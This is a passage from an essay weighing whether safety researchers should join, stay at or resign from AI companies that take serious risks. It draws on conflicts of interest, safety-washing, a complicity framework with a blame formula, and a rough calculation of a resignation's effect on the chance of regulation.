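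As evidence for the third reason, Ellen cites DeepMind's merger with Google Brain and a second-hand rumour, which she could not confirm, that managers had moved safety researchers onto product work. Anthropic's retreat from its promise on absolute risk is better evidence, though Anthropic later delayed training, which suggests that companies don't always give in to competition.

Money can affect judgement too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written shortly before he joined the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Employees who hold shares in Anthropic could lose a great deal if they persuade it to stop developing frontier AI. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being and keep reconsidering. In the comments, an Anthropic employee said their own shares had no noticeable effect on what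 they argued for inside the company. Another commenter replied, rightly, that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. An employee whose job is to judge whether a model is safe enough to release has an especially strong reason to give up the shares.

Safety-washing is the hardest of the four to measure. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, lists jobs at AI companies, and Ellen complained that it described these jobs as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. The charity disagreed with Ellen's conclusion and replied that working at one of these companies could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. A commenter asked whether such recommendations make the companies look good, which the charity's reply had not addressed.

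Another commenter defended taking the jobs, arguing that if people who care about safety refuse them, companies will hire less skilled and less concerned people, and the safety-washing will continue, "just marginally less effectively". The commenter also said that concerned employees can influence what their colleagues believe. Ellen would accept the worse staff, because outsiders could see more easily what the companies were like if less talented and "sketchy-looking" people worked there. She also thought a public refusal by the whole AI safety community might build support for restrictions.

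Part of this disagreement is about whether people are choosing alone or together. One applicant who turns down a job changes little, because somebody else takes it, but if hundreds of people refused together and explained why, they could leave a company short of skilled staff and damage its reputation. Ellen's advice is therefore more plausible for a community than for a person deciding alone. Similarly, one company's refusal to release a model achieves less than an agreement among rivals not to release one.

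Safety staff can also damage their employer's image. In September 2026 Hubinger publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Philip Morris, by contrast, left outside researchers to discover the problems with light cigarettes. The risk of safety-washing is lower when staff can speak freely. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that only writing about the job itself would need the company's approval, and promised to treat it as a strong reason to leave if other public writing became too difficult.

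### Contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose

Even if safety staff reduce total harm, some people would still object to helping a reckless company. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, offers a way to judge how serious that objection is. According to a review, the book opens with an experience of Lepora's. After a medical talk in a country at war, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

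The answer is an especially disturbing example of conditional safety advice. Lepora had no way to prevent the rapes, and condoms could protect the victims from disease and pregnancy. But a doctor's calm answer might also have made the soldier feel that there was a responsible way to commit rape.

According to Lepora and Goodin, people are complicit if they voluntarily do something that contributes, or could contribute, to another's wrongdoing, and know both that it contributes and that the act is wrong. They don't have to want the wrong to happen. In their 2017 summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from cooperation, in which people carry out a wrong together and each bears full responsibility, and from association that has no effect. For example, someone who forgives a crime long after it happened may be behaving badly but has not contributed to it.

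Complicity also comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online account of the framework, gives the formula as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and what they know. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has no responsibility for it, and so bears no blame. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm and whether the helper could undo it.

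Suppose the wrong is that a company builds or releases an AI system that puts everyone at serious risk without their consent. The factors apply differently to three people who help make the system safer:

| Factor | Employee | Outside adviser | Author of a published guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the company is doing | Often detailed | Limited to what the company reveals | General, since the author may not know who reads it |
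| How essential the help is | Very, if the release needs the employee's work or approval | Usually not very | Rarely essential to any one release |
| Closeness to the release | Close | Further away | Furthest |
| Whether the helper can undo it | Can stop working, but the company keeps finished work | Can stop advising, but the company keeps what it learned | Can revise the guide, but not recall copies |
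| Shared purpose | Often partial | Possible, especially if the company pays | None required |

In nearly every respect, a safety employee at a careless AI company bears more responsibility than an outside adviser or someone who writes a safety guide. But the guide writer may find it hardest to stop helping, because anyone can keep using the old text. American officials who helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons were in the outside adviser's position, since they helped secure an arsenal they would have preferred not to exist.

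How much a safety employee contributes to a release depends on what the company would have done without the safety work. If it would have released the same model anyway, the employee's precautions contributed little to the release and made it less harmful. But if the model would have been too dangerous or unreliable to release, the safety work made the release possible. The same uncertainty surrounds Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an employee can find out more easily than outsiders which case applies.

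A reckless AI company's purpose is to win. It accepts the danger of a catastrophe, though no AI company intends one. An employee who hopes the company will win therefore shares more of its purpose than one who would be glad to see it stop. Owning stock in the company doesn't prove that an employee shares its purpose, but it gives them a reason to.

The formula gives shared purpose a lot of weight. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1. If two people are both fully responsible for a small contribution (0.1) to a very serious wrong (0.9), the one who shares none of the company's purpose gets a blame score of 0.09, and the one who shares half of it gets 0.59. That gap seems too large for two people who did the same work, and it arises because the formula adds shared purpose separately instead of multiplying it by the contribution. The scores can't be measured anyway, so the framework is more useful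 as a list of questions than as a calculation.

Lepora and Goodin accept that being complicit "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", as when helping a warlord is the only way to feed people who would otherwise starve. But they insist that the helper has still contributed to something wrong and has to justify it. A safety employee can accept this and keep the job, but can't rely on good intentions alone to justify staying.

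### Staying or resigning

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He asked other researchers whether they would put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

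The idea of a committed developer has a weakness, because a company can train a model only if its researchers do the work. An outside adviser may have to accept that the company will go ahead, but if enough of its researchers refuse, it is no longer committed. But any one of them can still say truthfully that the others will carry on.

Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though the advice depends on their skills. He doesn't apply it to Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable precautions in place, so one more makes less difference. Carlsmith similarly counted the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic as a real argument against joining. Coxon's resignation fits this advice because it took nobody off a safety team.

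Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is that the company is probably good for the world on balance, because it can, for example, study the most advanced models and give governments credible evidence of danger. But Carlsmith also puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In Carlsmith's view, a person can rightly work for a company that does more harm than good if their own work does more good than harm. Carlsmith admits that people should normally expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so the burden of proof is on the person who takes the job.

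Earlier departures were less clearly protests. Shlegeris reported that most of the people he had talked to left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. A commenter disagreed and counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but its safety policies had not. Someone who leaves quietly deprives the company of their skills without warning the public.

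Coxon's warning did reach the public. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the following days, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The resignation was not the only cause, since the Hugging Face breach had already alarmed people that summer. Hubinger and Marks added to the alarm by publicly agreeing with much of what Coxon had said, and they kept their jobs.

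The ban formula gives a rough estimate of how much a resignation would have to raise the chance of a law to make up for the lost safety work. Suppose ten safety employees together cut their company's risk by 10%, each contributing equally, and there is a 20% chance of a law that would remove the remaining risk. If one of them leaves, the risk without a law rises from 90% to 91% of what it would be with no safety team. The overall risk stays the same if the resignation raises the chance of the law by about 0.9 percentage points. If the law would only halve the risk, the resignation would have to raise its chance by about 2 points.

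Most resignations probably don't change the chance of a law, but a widely read one might change it by more than 2 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that nine people can do nine-tenths of the work. If the employee who leaves is the only one managers trust, much more than a tenth of the work could be lost.

Employees can also threaten to leave unless the company makes a specific change, as in Shlegeris's example of efficient bargaining. If the company agrees, the safety team loses nobody. But managers have to believe the threat, and they have little reason to believe an employee who has always said that someone responsible must stay whatever the company does.
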